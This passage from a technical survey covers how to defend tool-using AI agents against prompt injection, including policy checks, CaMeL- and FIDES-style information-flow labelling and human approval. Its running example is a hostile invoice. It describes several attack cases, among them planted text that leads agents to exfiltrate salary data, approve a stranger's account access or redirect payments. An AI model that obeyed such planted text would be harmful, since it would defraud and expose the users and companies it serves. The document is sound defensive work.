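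Narrower scopes help only a little. A bank could offer a scope for transfers of up to $500, but an agent told to pay $100 could then pay $499. Some values don't exist when the user grants access. If the task is to pay a quarter of a credit card balance, nobody knows the amount until the agent looks it up. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can carry exact values, but it needs them in advance, so in a long task the user would have to approve one call after another.

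The alternative is a policy check, in which ordinary code outside the model examines each tool call and its arguments and blocks any call the policy doesn't allow.

### Seven inputs and seven requirements

Surapani and colleagues list seven inputs to such a decision. For an honest invoice, they might look like this:

| Input | Value for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Delegation chain | The accounts team, the company's set-up, the agent |
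| Operation | Schedule a payment |
| Target | The finance system |
| Arguments | The supplier, £1,840, the account on file |
| Delegated scope | One payment for this invoice, up to £20,000 |
| Time and session | Two minutes into the task, with no earlier payment for this invoice |
| Provenance | The amount came from an email and the account from the supplier's record |

Identity controls can supply the delegation chain and the scope, and the call contains the operation, target and arguments. Provenance is the hardest to obtain because software has to track each value through the agent's work.

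Surapani and colleagues also propose seven requirements for authorizing agents, without claiming that the list is complete:

1. **Attribution.** Every call traces back through a verified chain to a person.
2. **Explicit delegation.** The grant names the operations, resources, recipients, time window and purpose.
3. **Narrowing.** No hand-over passes on more authority than it received.
4. **Limits on combination.** The task limits what the agent may learn by combining permitted calls, as well as what each call may do.
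5. **Limits in time.** Authority ends with the task, and the user can withdraw it midway.
6. **Enforcement at run time.** A control outside the model checks each call before it takes effect.
7. **Reliable records.** The agent can't alter the log, and an investigator can connect each entry to a person.

For a single agent with a fixed set of tools in one organisation, Surapani and colleagues consider attribution and run-time enforcement essential and think most of the others can wait. The invoice agent fits that description but can pay out £4 million a day, so its owner should probably not delay them. Limits on combination are the least developed, and no mechanism in their review provides more than partial coverage. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, checks permissions on every call but does not limit combinations.

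### A refused call, step by step

Surapani and colleagues illustrate the process with a calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address.

1. The system gives the assistant permission to read that week's calendar and nothing else.
2. The assistant reads the calendar, and the system labels the text of the invitations as untrusted.
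3. The model proposes fetching the salary from the personnel system. The policy check refuses, because that system is outside the task and the request came from untrusted text.
4. The model proposes emailing the outside address. The policy check refuses again, because the user gave no permission to send anything.
5. The system records the refusals and shows them to the user, who can confirm them, approve the action once or narrow its scope.

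Neither refusal requires anyone to recognise the invitation as malicious, but the result depends on where the check runs. A check beside the model can examine the proposed email, but it can't connect it to the invitation unless other software supplies that history. A check around the mail tool can block outside recipients, but it can't tell whether the user wanted this message. The mail service receives only a valid token and an address. The software that runs the agent's loop has the most context, but a helper agent might reach the mail service by another route, so Surapani and colleagues recommend checks in several places.

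### Writing the policy by hand

A person can write the rules in advance when the agent's job is narrow and repetitive. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes one such rule, which allows payments only to a list of known payees. Its test used banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday jobs while exposed to planted text meant to divert them. The rule blocked all seven calls that the models directed at the attacker. However, neither of the two 2026 models completed the attacker's task even without the rule, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection the rule adds.

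*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn a company's existing written policy into rules once, before deployment, and ordinary code then enforces them. Many of the model's rules were defective. For example, it turned an instruction to authenticate customers before any action into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that performed the authentication. Automatic checks found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer. Without those checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not have worked.

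### Deriving the policy from the user's request

An assistant that does many jobs needs different permissions for each. In *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025), a model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent reads any untrusted text. The rules cover both tool names and arguments, and ordinary code checks each call and blocks any that no rule allows.

Suppose a user asks an agent to do the jobs listed in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. If Alice's list includes posting a summary to Slack, the agent needs more permissions, and the model proposes a new policy. A program called an SMT solver, which decides whether logical statements can be true, compares the two. Writing A(P) for the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

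A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A new policy that allows anything the old one didn't needs approval, either from a person or under a setting chosen in advance. Planted text might fool the model that writes the policy, but it can't widen the agent's permissions without triggering this approval step.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. The first policy alone reduced it to 2.5%. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval. The 1.0% figure comes from a setting that approved all of them automatically. When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded.

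PAuth, the system in Sharma and colleagues' paper, lets the services that the agent calls decide whether to allow each action. The user signs the task, and each service uses its own language model to translate it into a short program. Ordinary code then extracts the exact call that the service should expect. For example, the task might be to pay a quarter of a Citi card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Chase would then expect a transfer to that card for a quarter of the balance. Citi signs the balance it returns, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300. If the agent tries to pay $301, or pay someone else, Chase asks the user.

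Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth with 634 calls that departed from the user's task, and it stopped every one and asked for permission. All 100 legitimate tasks finished without a permission request when their descriptions contained every detail, but only 71 did with their original wording. The researchers wrote the bad calls themselves, so the test measures how well PAuth catches such calls, not how easily an attacker can fool an agent. Each service also has to receive the user's task and run its own model, at $0.002 to $0.038 per task per service.

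MiniScope stays closer to existing OAuth permissions. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it calculates a minimal set of permissions for the agent's plan and asks the user to approve it. A plan may have more than one minimal set, because many Google operations accept any of several scopes and Google leaves the choice to the developer. Even the smallest scope for making transfers would not restrict the agent to sending Bob $100.

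### Asking a model to judge each call

A second model can read the conversation and decide whether each call follows the policy. This is flexible, but it requires more computation, and the judge may also be open to persuasion. In Yu and colleagues' airline tests, simulations took 74% longer on average with such a judge than with fixed rules. When the judge was a strong model, its effect on task success was similar to that of the fixed rules. With a weaker local model as judge, the agent completed only 16% of tasks on all five attempts, compared with 32% under the fixed rules.

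In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) found that putting the policy in the agent's own instructions is unreliable, though it takes less work. Hossen tested browser agents logged in as the user. When the user asked for a summary of a web page, a two-sentence note on the page led the agent to approve a stranger's access to the user's account. Across this test and a similar one, the attack succeeded in all 73 runs without a defence. When Hossen told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorize access, the agent still approved it in 7 of 10 runs. With the same instruction, only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded on another version of the pages, which had labels such as "untrusted" in the code, so a developer who tested only that version would have greatly overestimated the protection.

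Hossen then had the service check each request against the accounts or addresses named in the user's task. The agents sent the bad request in all 70 runs, and the service refused it every time. The service accepted the request in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it.

### Fixed rules and task-derived rules compared

Yu and colleagues compared their fixed rules with Progent's automatic ones on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using the same open model for both.

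| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, automatic policy | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

There were only 16 tasks, so the difference between the two systems in the last column could be due to chance. Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent involved two requests, one to pay a bill "like last month" and one to pay the bill in a named file. Neither request included the payee's account number, so a policy derived from either one could not specify which account to pay. The NOMOS policy allowed payments only to payees that the user had named or paid before, which excluded the attacker however the user worded the request. It also blocked payment of a genuine bill from a new payee.

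Almost every job the invoice agent does is like this. The request is always to process the invoice, and the details are in a document that a stranger may have written. A fixed company policy therefore suits the agent better than one derived from each request.

### Proposals for putting the task in a token

A service can check a call against the task only if it receives a trustworthy description of the task. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) proposes a token that ties each action to a registered user intent and, optionally, to a step in an approved workflow. The token identifies the agent by a checksum, a short code calculated from the agent's prompt, tools and configuration, so an altered agent no longer matches. The prototype blocked every threat in its test, but the paper leaves the full evaluation for later. Like attestation, the token wouldn't stop the invoice attack if updating bank details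 were an approved step.

The Internet Engineering Task Force is also considering drafts in this area, and Surapani and colleagues summarise their status as of August 2026. The broadest, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, aims to preserve the user's context as agents delegate work. It came from individual contributors, and no working group had adopted it. It implies that something should check calls at run time but doesn't specify how. OAuth 2.1, which the Model Context Protocol uses for authorization, was also still a draft. No published standard defines how to turn a plain-language task into limits that a service can enforce, so a company that wants this now has to build it.

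### Dropping privileges to those of the author

Under David C's rule, a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This rule does not require a description of the task. If the text has several authors, the agent may, on a strict reading, take only the actions that each of them is allowed to take.

Surapani and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which an agent that has read untrusted text may continue reading but needs fresh authorization before it changes or sends anything.

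Both versions make the agent less useful because one email can restrict the rest of a session. An assistant that has checked its user's inbox couldn't then book a meeting room without a new session or an approval. Under the strict rule, the invoice agent could only prepare a draft payment for a clerk. The strict rule also depends on knowing who wrote the text, which is hard when senders can forge addresses and forward other people's messages.

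Yu and colleagues' results give some idea of how much an even milder restriction can reduce an agent's usefulness. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, their rules stopped the agent from writing to people, channels or web addresses that the user hadn't named. The attack success rate fell from 70.5% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 90.5% to 14.3%. Many of those tasks required the agent to find a name in a message and act on it. Completion fell much less on travel tasks, from 75% to 70%.

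### Limits on destinations, and sandboxes

A narrower rule limits where the agent may send data. In the second of Hossen's tests, the user asked an agent to complete the setup tasks in a guide, and a note in the guide gave an attacker's address for receiving the account's billing events. The agent registered that address in all 20 unprotected runs. The protected service accepted only an address that the user had typed. This stopped the attack, but the service would also have rejected a genuine address in an honest guide, and the user would have had to repeat the request with the address included.

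An approved destination isn't always safe, so a rule that checks only the recipient will miss some leaks. EchoLeak sent data out through an approved Microsoft service, and Alibaba Cloud asked in its message for a reply to its own domain. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named for a harmless message.

A sandbox restricts the files, programs and network connections available to an agent. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a strict version built on seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The agent ran in a compartment that gave it only the functions its task needed. Across 249 AgentDojo attack cases, a fooled model made 2,095 calls to functions outside its compartment, and the kernel blocked them all.

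Sandboxes are most useful for agents that run commands on a computer. Surapani and colleagues point out that a sandbox may stop a command to delete every file but can't determine whether an email serves the user's task. The invoice agent does its most dangerous work in the finance system, where a sandbox around the agent does little to limit what a permitted call can do.

### A policy for the invoice agent

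Suppose the company issues a numbered purchase order for everything it buys, and its invoices come to about £300,000 on a normal day. It could enforce these rules in ordinary code:

1. Each task covers one supplier, which the code finds from the order number before the model reads the invoice.
2. The agent may schedule one payment per order, to the account on file, if the amount matches the order and is no more than £20,000.
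3. Payments may not exceed £400,000 in a day.
4. The agent may not change bank details. It may only pass a request to the accounts team, who call the supplier on the number already on file.
5. The agent may email only the supplier's address on file, using a standard message that the code fills in from the company's records.
6. The code refuses everything else.

An honest supplier sends an invoice for £1,840. The order number identifies the supplier, and the model proposes a payment of £1,840. The order is open and the amounts match, so the code allows the payment and sends the standard confirmation without anyone in the accounts team having to do anything.

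The hostile invoice carries the same supplier's name and the grey paragraph. If it has no valid order number, the code passes it to a person before the model starts work. If the attacker has learned the number and amount of an open order, the invoice reaches the model, which follows the paragraph and proposes changing the bank details. Rule 4 stops the change, whatever the paragraph says, and the accounts team receives a request to check it. If the model also schedules the payment, the money goes to the real supplier's existing account, possibly early, and the attacker gets nothing.

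These rules also delay suppliers who really have changed banks. If each of the 3,000 suppliers does so once every ten years, the accounts team will have 300 changes a year to confirm, or slightly more than one each working day. Mismatched invoices will probably take more time, since there will be ten a day if 5% don't match an order.

### How the policy can fail

The rules work partly because they are specific. One of Yu and colleagues' rules was meant to stop changes that the user hadn't requested, but the code checked only whether the user had requested some change. When a user asked an agent to send an email, planted text got the agent to create a calendar event as well, and the rule allowed it. Making a vague task more specific can also let an attacker influence what the user authorizes. PAuth doesn't accept an address that the agent finds in a file, so the agent may read the file first,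 add the address to the task and ask the user to sign the new version. If an attacker wrote the file, the attacker's address becomes part of the authorized task unless the user notices it and refuses to sign.

Permitted calls can also be harmful in combination, as when an agent reads a confidential file and then emails its contents. In Yu and colleagues' tests with a second model, a user only asked a question, but planted text led the agent to make four payments of $10,000. The policy allowed each payment because the recipients were known payees. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which tests another system of rules, attributes four of that system's failures to a missing rule about a pair of calls. The invoice agent's daily limit covers one obvious combination, but the agent's owner can't expect to think of every harmful one.

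Free text is hard to check. Code can compare an account number with a list, but it can't reliably tell whether a paragraph contains a secret. One AgentDojo attack hides stolen data in the memo of a $0 payment. NOMOS blocked the payment because the recipient was unknown, but it would have allowed one with the same memo to a known payee. The invoice agent's fifth rule avoids this problem by not letting the model write any text, but this also prevents the agent from answering a supplier's question.

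Surapani and colleagues warn that if the model writing the policy reads planted text, it could be manipulated into giving itself more authority. PAuth reduces this danger by showing the translating model only the task and descriptions of the tools. Progent's model reads tool results when it updates a policy, which is why wider permissions need approval. Both systems assume that the original request is honest. This assumption fails for the invoice agent if the company treats each incoming email as the request, because the attacker would then be writing the task. A model could read the grey paragraph, conclude that the job includes changing bank details, and add a rule allowing it before the agent made any calls. The company should write the rules itself, or have a model draft them from its own accounting manual and ask someone in accounts to read them before they take effect.

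## Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

A policy check examines a tool call after the model has proposed it, when an attacker's text may already have shaped the proposal. Developers can also arrange an agent so that the model choosing the actions never reads untrusted text. Because an attacker can fool the model that does read it, they give that model no control over the tools.

### Two models with different jobs

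Willison proposed the basic arrangement in April 2023 and called it the dual LLM (large language model) pattern. The planner model reads the user's request, chooses the actions and has access to the tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools, so the worst it can do is return a misleading answer.

That answer could contain planted instructions, so the planner mustn't read it either. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, explain how the two models can still work together. If a user wants to email an address given in a document, the quarantined model finds the address, and ordinary code stores it under a name such as $VAR. The planner asks for an email to $VAR, and the code fills in the real address when it makes the call, so the planner never reads any of the document.

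This prevents untrusted text from choosing actions, but not from changing the values those actions use. The document's author can't make the planner send a second email, but can still supply a false address for the first.

### CaMeL: the plan as a program

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind tackled this weakness in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), adds labels to the two-model arrangement. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

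1. The planner receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program sets out which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value in a set format, such as an email address.
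4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy check examines the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

For example, a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting at 3pm. The program reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message. Text planted in the channel can't add a fourth step. It might make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, but that address would carry the channel's label, and a policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the message. The policy would also block the message if the address really was Bob's, because it would have the same label.

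CaMeL runs these checks as the program goes along, so an agent may do a lot of work before reaching a step that the policy forbids. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before it starts. One of their rules concerns payments:

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path", and a tainted value is one that untrusted data has influenced. The program must therefore never send money if the recipient or the amount is tainted. If the checker finds a path that breaks the rule, it returns that path to the planner, which can rewrite the program. The checker simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

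### The cost in unfinished tasks

CaMeL blocks nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, but agents that use it finish fewer of the ordinary tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the reported loss for systems of this kind as up to 30%. Other researchers have since rerun CaMeL with newer models.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran it three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. They ran it with and without its policy checks, and kept the two-model arrangement in both cases. Some runs under attack didn't finish, and the table leaves those out.

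| CaMeL rerun | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, policy checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Tasks completed, policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Successful attacks, policy checks off | 1 of 240 | 4 of 382 |
| Successful attacks, policy checks on | 0 of 231 | 0 of 357 |

The two-model arrangement alone stopped more than 99% of the attacks. The policy checks stopped the rest, but almost halved the number of tasks completed. Garby and colleagues explain that about two thirds of the attacks needed a tool call or file that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. AgentDojo's attackers don't adapt to this. An attacker who could predict the program would target the calls it does contain, and the policy checks would then matter more.

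*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a worse result for usefulness across all of AgentDojo. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. Strict rules may not be the only reason CaMeL completed so few. In the reruns for *MetaPermit* (2026), which used only one model, MiniMax-M2.7, CaMeL often retrieved the right bill or email and then stopped without answering the user or carrying out the request. An agent that stops early also fails to do what the attacker wants, so a low attack success rate can overstate how well a defense works.

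The planner has to write programs well, which is a particular problem for small models. *CapLite* (2026) records a run in which CaMeL, using a small Qwen model, called the model 30 times without using any tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on professional tasks that several agents carry out together. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

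CaMeL also costs more to run than an unprotected agent because it uses more tokens, the fragments of text that models process. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Developers also have to document the exact format of every tool's results, because the planner must write code to handle them before it has seen any.

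### FIDES and its rule for combining labels

Microsoft's FIDES also hides untrusted content from the planner, but the planner chooses one step at a time instead of writing a whole program first. It can look at the hidden content if necessary, but doing so restricts what it may do afterwards. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules.

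Every value has an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. If the system makes a value z from x and y, it labels z as follows:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

The join operator, ⊔, combines two labels so that the restrictions of both apply. A value made from trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read x, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read y, only Bob and Carol may read a value made from x and y.

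The same rule covers a model's output, which takes the join of the labels on everything the model read. If the planner read a single untrusted email, all its later tool calls would therefore be untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES puts a tool's result in a variable whenever reading the result would make the planner's label more restrictive. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. If the planner does read them, its label becomes more restrictive for the rest of the task.

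Two policies use these labels. The first allows a call with serious consequences only if trusted data led to it, and the second allows information to go only to people who may read it. Developers can relax the first policy for particular arguments. For instance, they could let the text of a message come from a web search but still require a trusted recipient.

Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

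| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Policy checks reduced the number of tasks an ordinary agent completed. Hiding content in variables recovered much of that loss, except on travel tasks, where GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

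Without checks, attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES, after the researchers removed results that the benchmark had scored incorrectly. With checks, no attack succeeded against either agent. But this result depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, and a company deploying an agent has no list of future attacks to work from.

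### Simpler designs for narrower agents

Many agents do one kind of job and don't need a defense as elaborate as CaMeL or FIDES. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, and describe six design patterns for more limited agents. All six require that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger a harmful action.

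| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Returning tool results to the model, or letting it go beyond a fixed list of actions | As the user, request any action on the list |
| Plan then execute | Changing the list of actions after reading tool results | Change the contents of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | Reading documents together, or giving the models that read them harmful tools | Get a false answer about the attacker's own document |
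| Dual LLM | Letting the planner read untrusted content | Supply a false value that the planner passes on |
| Code then execute | Departing from a program written in advance | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Keeping the user's request in the input after the model has acted on it | Influence that first action |

The paper illustrates map-reduce with a request to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and returns only a yes or no on whether the file is an invoice. A hostile file can cause a false yes, but its author could have achieved the same by submitting a real invoice. The hostile file can't affect how the system treats the other files or where the email goes.

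### Agents that call other agents or use a screen

Large jobs increasingly involve several agents, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each one separately isn't enough. In their demonstration, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. A second agent reads the applicant database and a third sends messages. All three use CaMeL, with its policy checks switched off. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database.

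The first two agents correctly keep the database text away from their planners. The coordinating agent then includes the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treats any request as a trusted instruction, even if it contains untrusted text. The messaging agent's planner reads the planted text and adds a line to its program that emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

The researchers' repair sends the request and the data separately. The request is only an instruction to send the content provided, and the content is passed as a variable that the planner can't read. The researchers tested this on AgentDojo tasks that they had divided among several agents. Averaged across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with the repair. Most of the successful attacks were against two older models.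 None succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without protection, but the researchers caution against reading this as immunity to stronger attacks.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. They normally look at the screen after every click to decide what to do next, and a web page on that screen can contain an attacker's instructions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the planner write a long program in advance, with branches for the situations it predicts. A quarantined vision model answers questions such as whether a cookie notice is visible and where a button is. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 213 lines, compared with 5 calls and 52 lines on AgentDojo.

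On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop applications, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 automatically scored tasks without this protection. The protected version completed 31 of them on its first attempt, and 62 when the best of five attempts counted. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A version built on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it resent the full history to the planner at every step.

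An attacker can't add a step to such a program but may be able to influence which branch it takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. When they put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code caught only some versions of this attack. Labels and policies are also hard to apply to clicks, because a click at the same point on the screen might close a notice on one page and confirm a purchase on another.

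### The hostile invoice in a labelled program

The invoice agent's job is the same each time, so the company could write and review one program in advance:

```
invoice = read_email(message)
number, amount = quarantined_model(invoice)
order = find_open_order(number, amount)
supplier = look_up_supplier(order)
schedule_payment(order.amount, supplier.account)
send_confirmation(order.amount, supplier.email)
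```

The hostile invoice arrives with the grey paragraph, a real supplier's name, and the number and amount of an open order for £1,840. The interpreter labels the values as follows:

| Step | Value | Integrity label | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the email | The whole invoice, with the grey paragraph | Untrusted | The sender and the accounts team |
| Extract the fields | The order number and £1,840 | Untrusted | The sender and the accounts team |
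| Find the order | The company's record of the order | Trusted, under an exception | The supplier and the accounts team |
| Look up the supplier | The account and email address on file | Trusted | The supplier and the accounts team |
| Schedule the payment | £1,840 to the account on file | Trusted, so the call may go ahead | The supplier and the accounts team |
| Send the confirmation | A standard message to the address on file | Trusted, so the call may go ahead | The supplier is allowed to read it |

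The third step needs an exception because the sender chose which order to look up. Under the joining rule, the result inherits the order number's untrusted label, and so does everything that follows, so the payment would fail even for an honest invoice. The company therefore treats its own record of the order as trusted if ordinary code finds one open order with exactly this number and amount. Relabelling untrusted data as trusted is called endorsement. The exception is narrow because the sender can pick out an existing order but can't supply the payee or set a new amount.

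The grey paragraph reaches only the quarantined model. Even if it completely fools that model, it can't change any bank details, because the model has no tools and the program has no line that changes them. The model could return the wrong order number or amount, but at worst the company would pay a real supplier early.

### False data in the expected field

Suppose the company still wants the agent to handle changes of bank details, so it adds a line to the program to update the supplier's record if an invoice includes notice of a new account. An attacker can then succeed with a false notice that contains no instructions. The quarantined model correctly extracts the account number, and the program enters it in the supplier's record as planned.

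The new account number carries an untrusted label, so a strict policy would block it from being saved. The policy would also block an honest supplier's new account number, which would have the same label. If the company endorses account numbers from invoices, both get through. Labels record who could have written a value, so they can't show whether the value is true. Kim and colleagues list this attack as malicious data injection, separately from prompt injection, and their examples include false values for financial transactions.

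Garby and colleagues found the same limit. They built their own agent, Randori, and ran it under attack 1,296 times. Only two attacks succeeded, both on a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. CaMeL's designers saw the same case in their evaluation and placed it outside the threats CaMeL is meant to stop.

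Labels can also disappear when an agent saves data. If the program stores the attacker's account number in the finance system without its label, the next program to read it will treat it as trusted company data. Costa and colleagues' rules prevent this by labelling whatever a tool writes, but an ordinary finance system probably has nowhere to keep such a label. The invented company would have to add one, or stop the agent from editing records it later relies on.

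Even the code that tracks the labels can have mistakes. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into longer text. They also found that a program can leak a secret by skipping a step. If a secret determines whether a program changes another value, CaMeL labels that value as secret only when the change happens. Otherwise, the unchanged value still reveals something about the secret but isn't labeled as secret, so the program can send it to anyone.

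Randori runs on an interpreter designed to rule out such leaks. Garby and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that changing the untrusted inputs can't change the probability of any trusted result, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof assumes that developers label the sources correctly and that the program never endorses untrusted data as trusted.

### When the next step depends on the text

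Some tasks can't have a fixed plan. If a user asks an agent to deal with everything on a to-do list, the planner needs the contents of the list before it can plan. Costa and colleagues call these tasks data-dependent. Such tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks. When CaMeL failed ordinary tasks in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, it was usually because the planner had to commit to a plan before it had the data.

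A planner can defeat this restriction by writing a program that lets an attacker choose the action. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In Garby and colleagues' reruns without policy checks, CaMeL's planner wrote a program with an option for each tool, so that it could carry out whatever instruction it found in the file. Two attacks succeeded this way, even though the program never departed from its plan.

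A safer method is to limit how much information from the text reaches the planner. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the user wants a calendar entry if any of three emails asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and the planner receives only that answer. An attacker can cause an unwanted calendar entry but can't make the agent forward the emails. The same method could let the model choose among eight actions, which would give an attacker as much influence as three yes-or-no answers. Whether this is safe depends on the actions, since even one yes-or-no answer can do harm if a yes triggers a payment.

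Endorsement gives the agent more freedom by letting a particular piece of untrusted data influence an action. In Randori, the planner makes any endorsements while writing the program, before the agent reads any of the data, so planted text can't trigger one. Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice the share CaMeL completed with its policy checks on, although Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. Without endorsement, Randori's completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another. These differences are rough because there were only 16 tasks. Both successful attacks on Randori relied on an endorsement, and turning endorsement off blocked them.

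A person can make this decision instead. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a successor to FIDES that tells the planner about the labels and policies so that it can avoid violating the policies. If the planner needs to read untrusted data, it can ask the user to endorse the data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user would endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than FIDES, and its completion rate without human help was up to 9% higher. It needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, but none of the WASP tasks are data-dependent.

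Kolluri and colleagues also think that the usual comparisons overstate how much protection limits an agent. Researchers normally count a task as failed if a policy blocks one of its steps, but let the unprotected agent do anything without asking. Many commercial agents, however, ask for approval before any action with serious consequences. Compared with those agents, one that can show that most of its actions are safe needs fewer approvals from its user.

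Endorsing a whole email is dangerous because a single approval lets through all ten jobs, even if an attacker wrote one of them. The accounts team also still has to call suppliers, because a clerk can't tell from an invoice whether a new account number is genuine.

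## Human approval before an action, detection and recovery after it

People are useful for decisions that software can't settle, such as whether a supplier's new bank account is genuine. But they approve carelessly when an agent asks too often, and some attacks will get past both the person and the software. The company therefore also needs records that reveal an attack and a way to undo its effects.

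### Choosing which actions wait for a person

The choice between requiring human approval before an action and relying on detection and recovery after it depends mostly on how much harm the action could do and whether anyone could reverse it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a confirmation step when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. Money transfers, deletions, permission changes and external messages don't all need the same oversight, but the designer should choose a rule for each.

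Whether an action is reversible often depends on the system around it. Deleting a file does little harm if there is a backup. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, therefore suggests that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from the action, so that people don't treat all actions of one type as equally risky. A company can also make an action easier to reverse. If the finance system holds each payment for a day before sending it to the bank, a clerk can cancel it during that time.

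For the invoice agent, the choices might look like this:

| Action | Possible harm | Can the company reverse it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule a payment that matches an order, to the account on file | Up to £20,000 | Yes, until the money leaves | No approval, but a policy check and a day's delay |
| Schedule any other payment | Up to £20,000 | Yes, until the money leaves | A clerk decides |
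| Change bank details | Every later payment to that supplier | The record, but perhaps not the payments | A clerk phones the supplier first |
| Send a standard confirmation | Very little | No | No approval |
| Send a message the model wrote | Disclosure or fraud in the company's name | No | A clerk reads the message and checks the recipient |

### What the approver needs to see

An approval request normally describes only the next step, which may look harmless. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user allowed the agent to send files, and the auditor is the right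 recipient, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers, with 20 people using each. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
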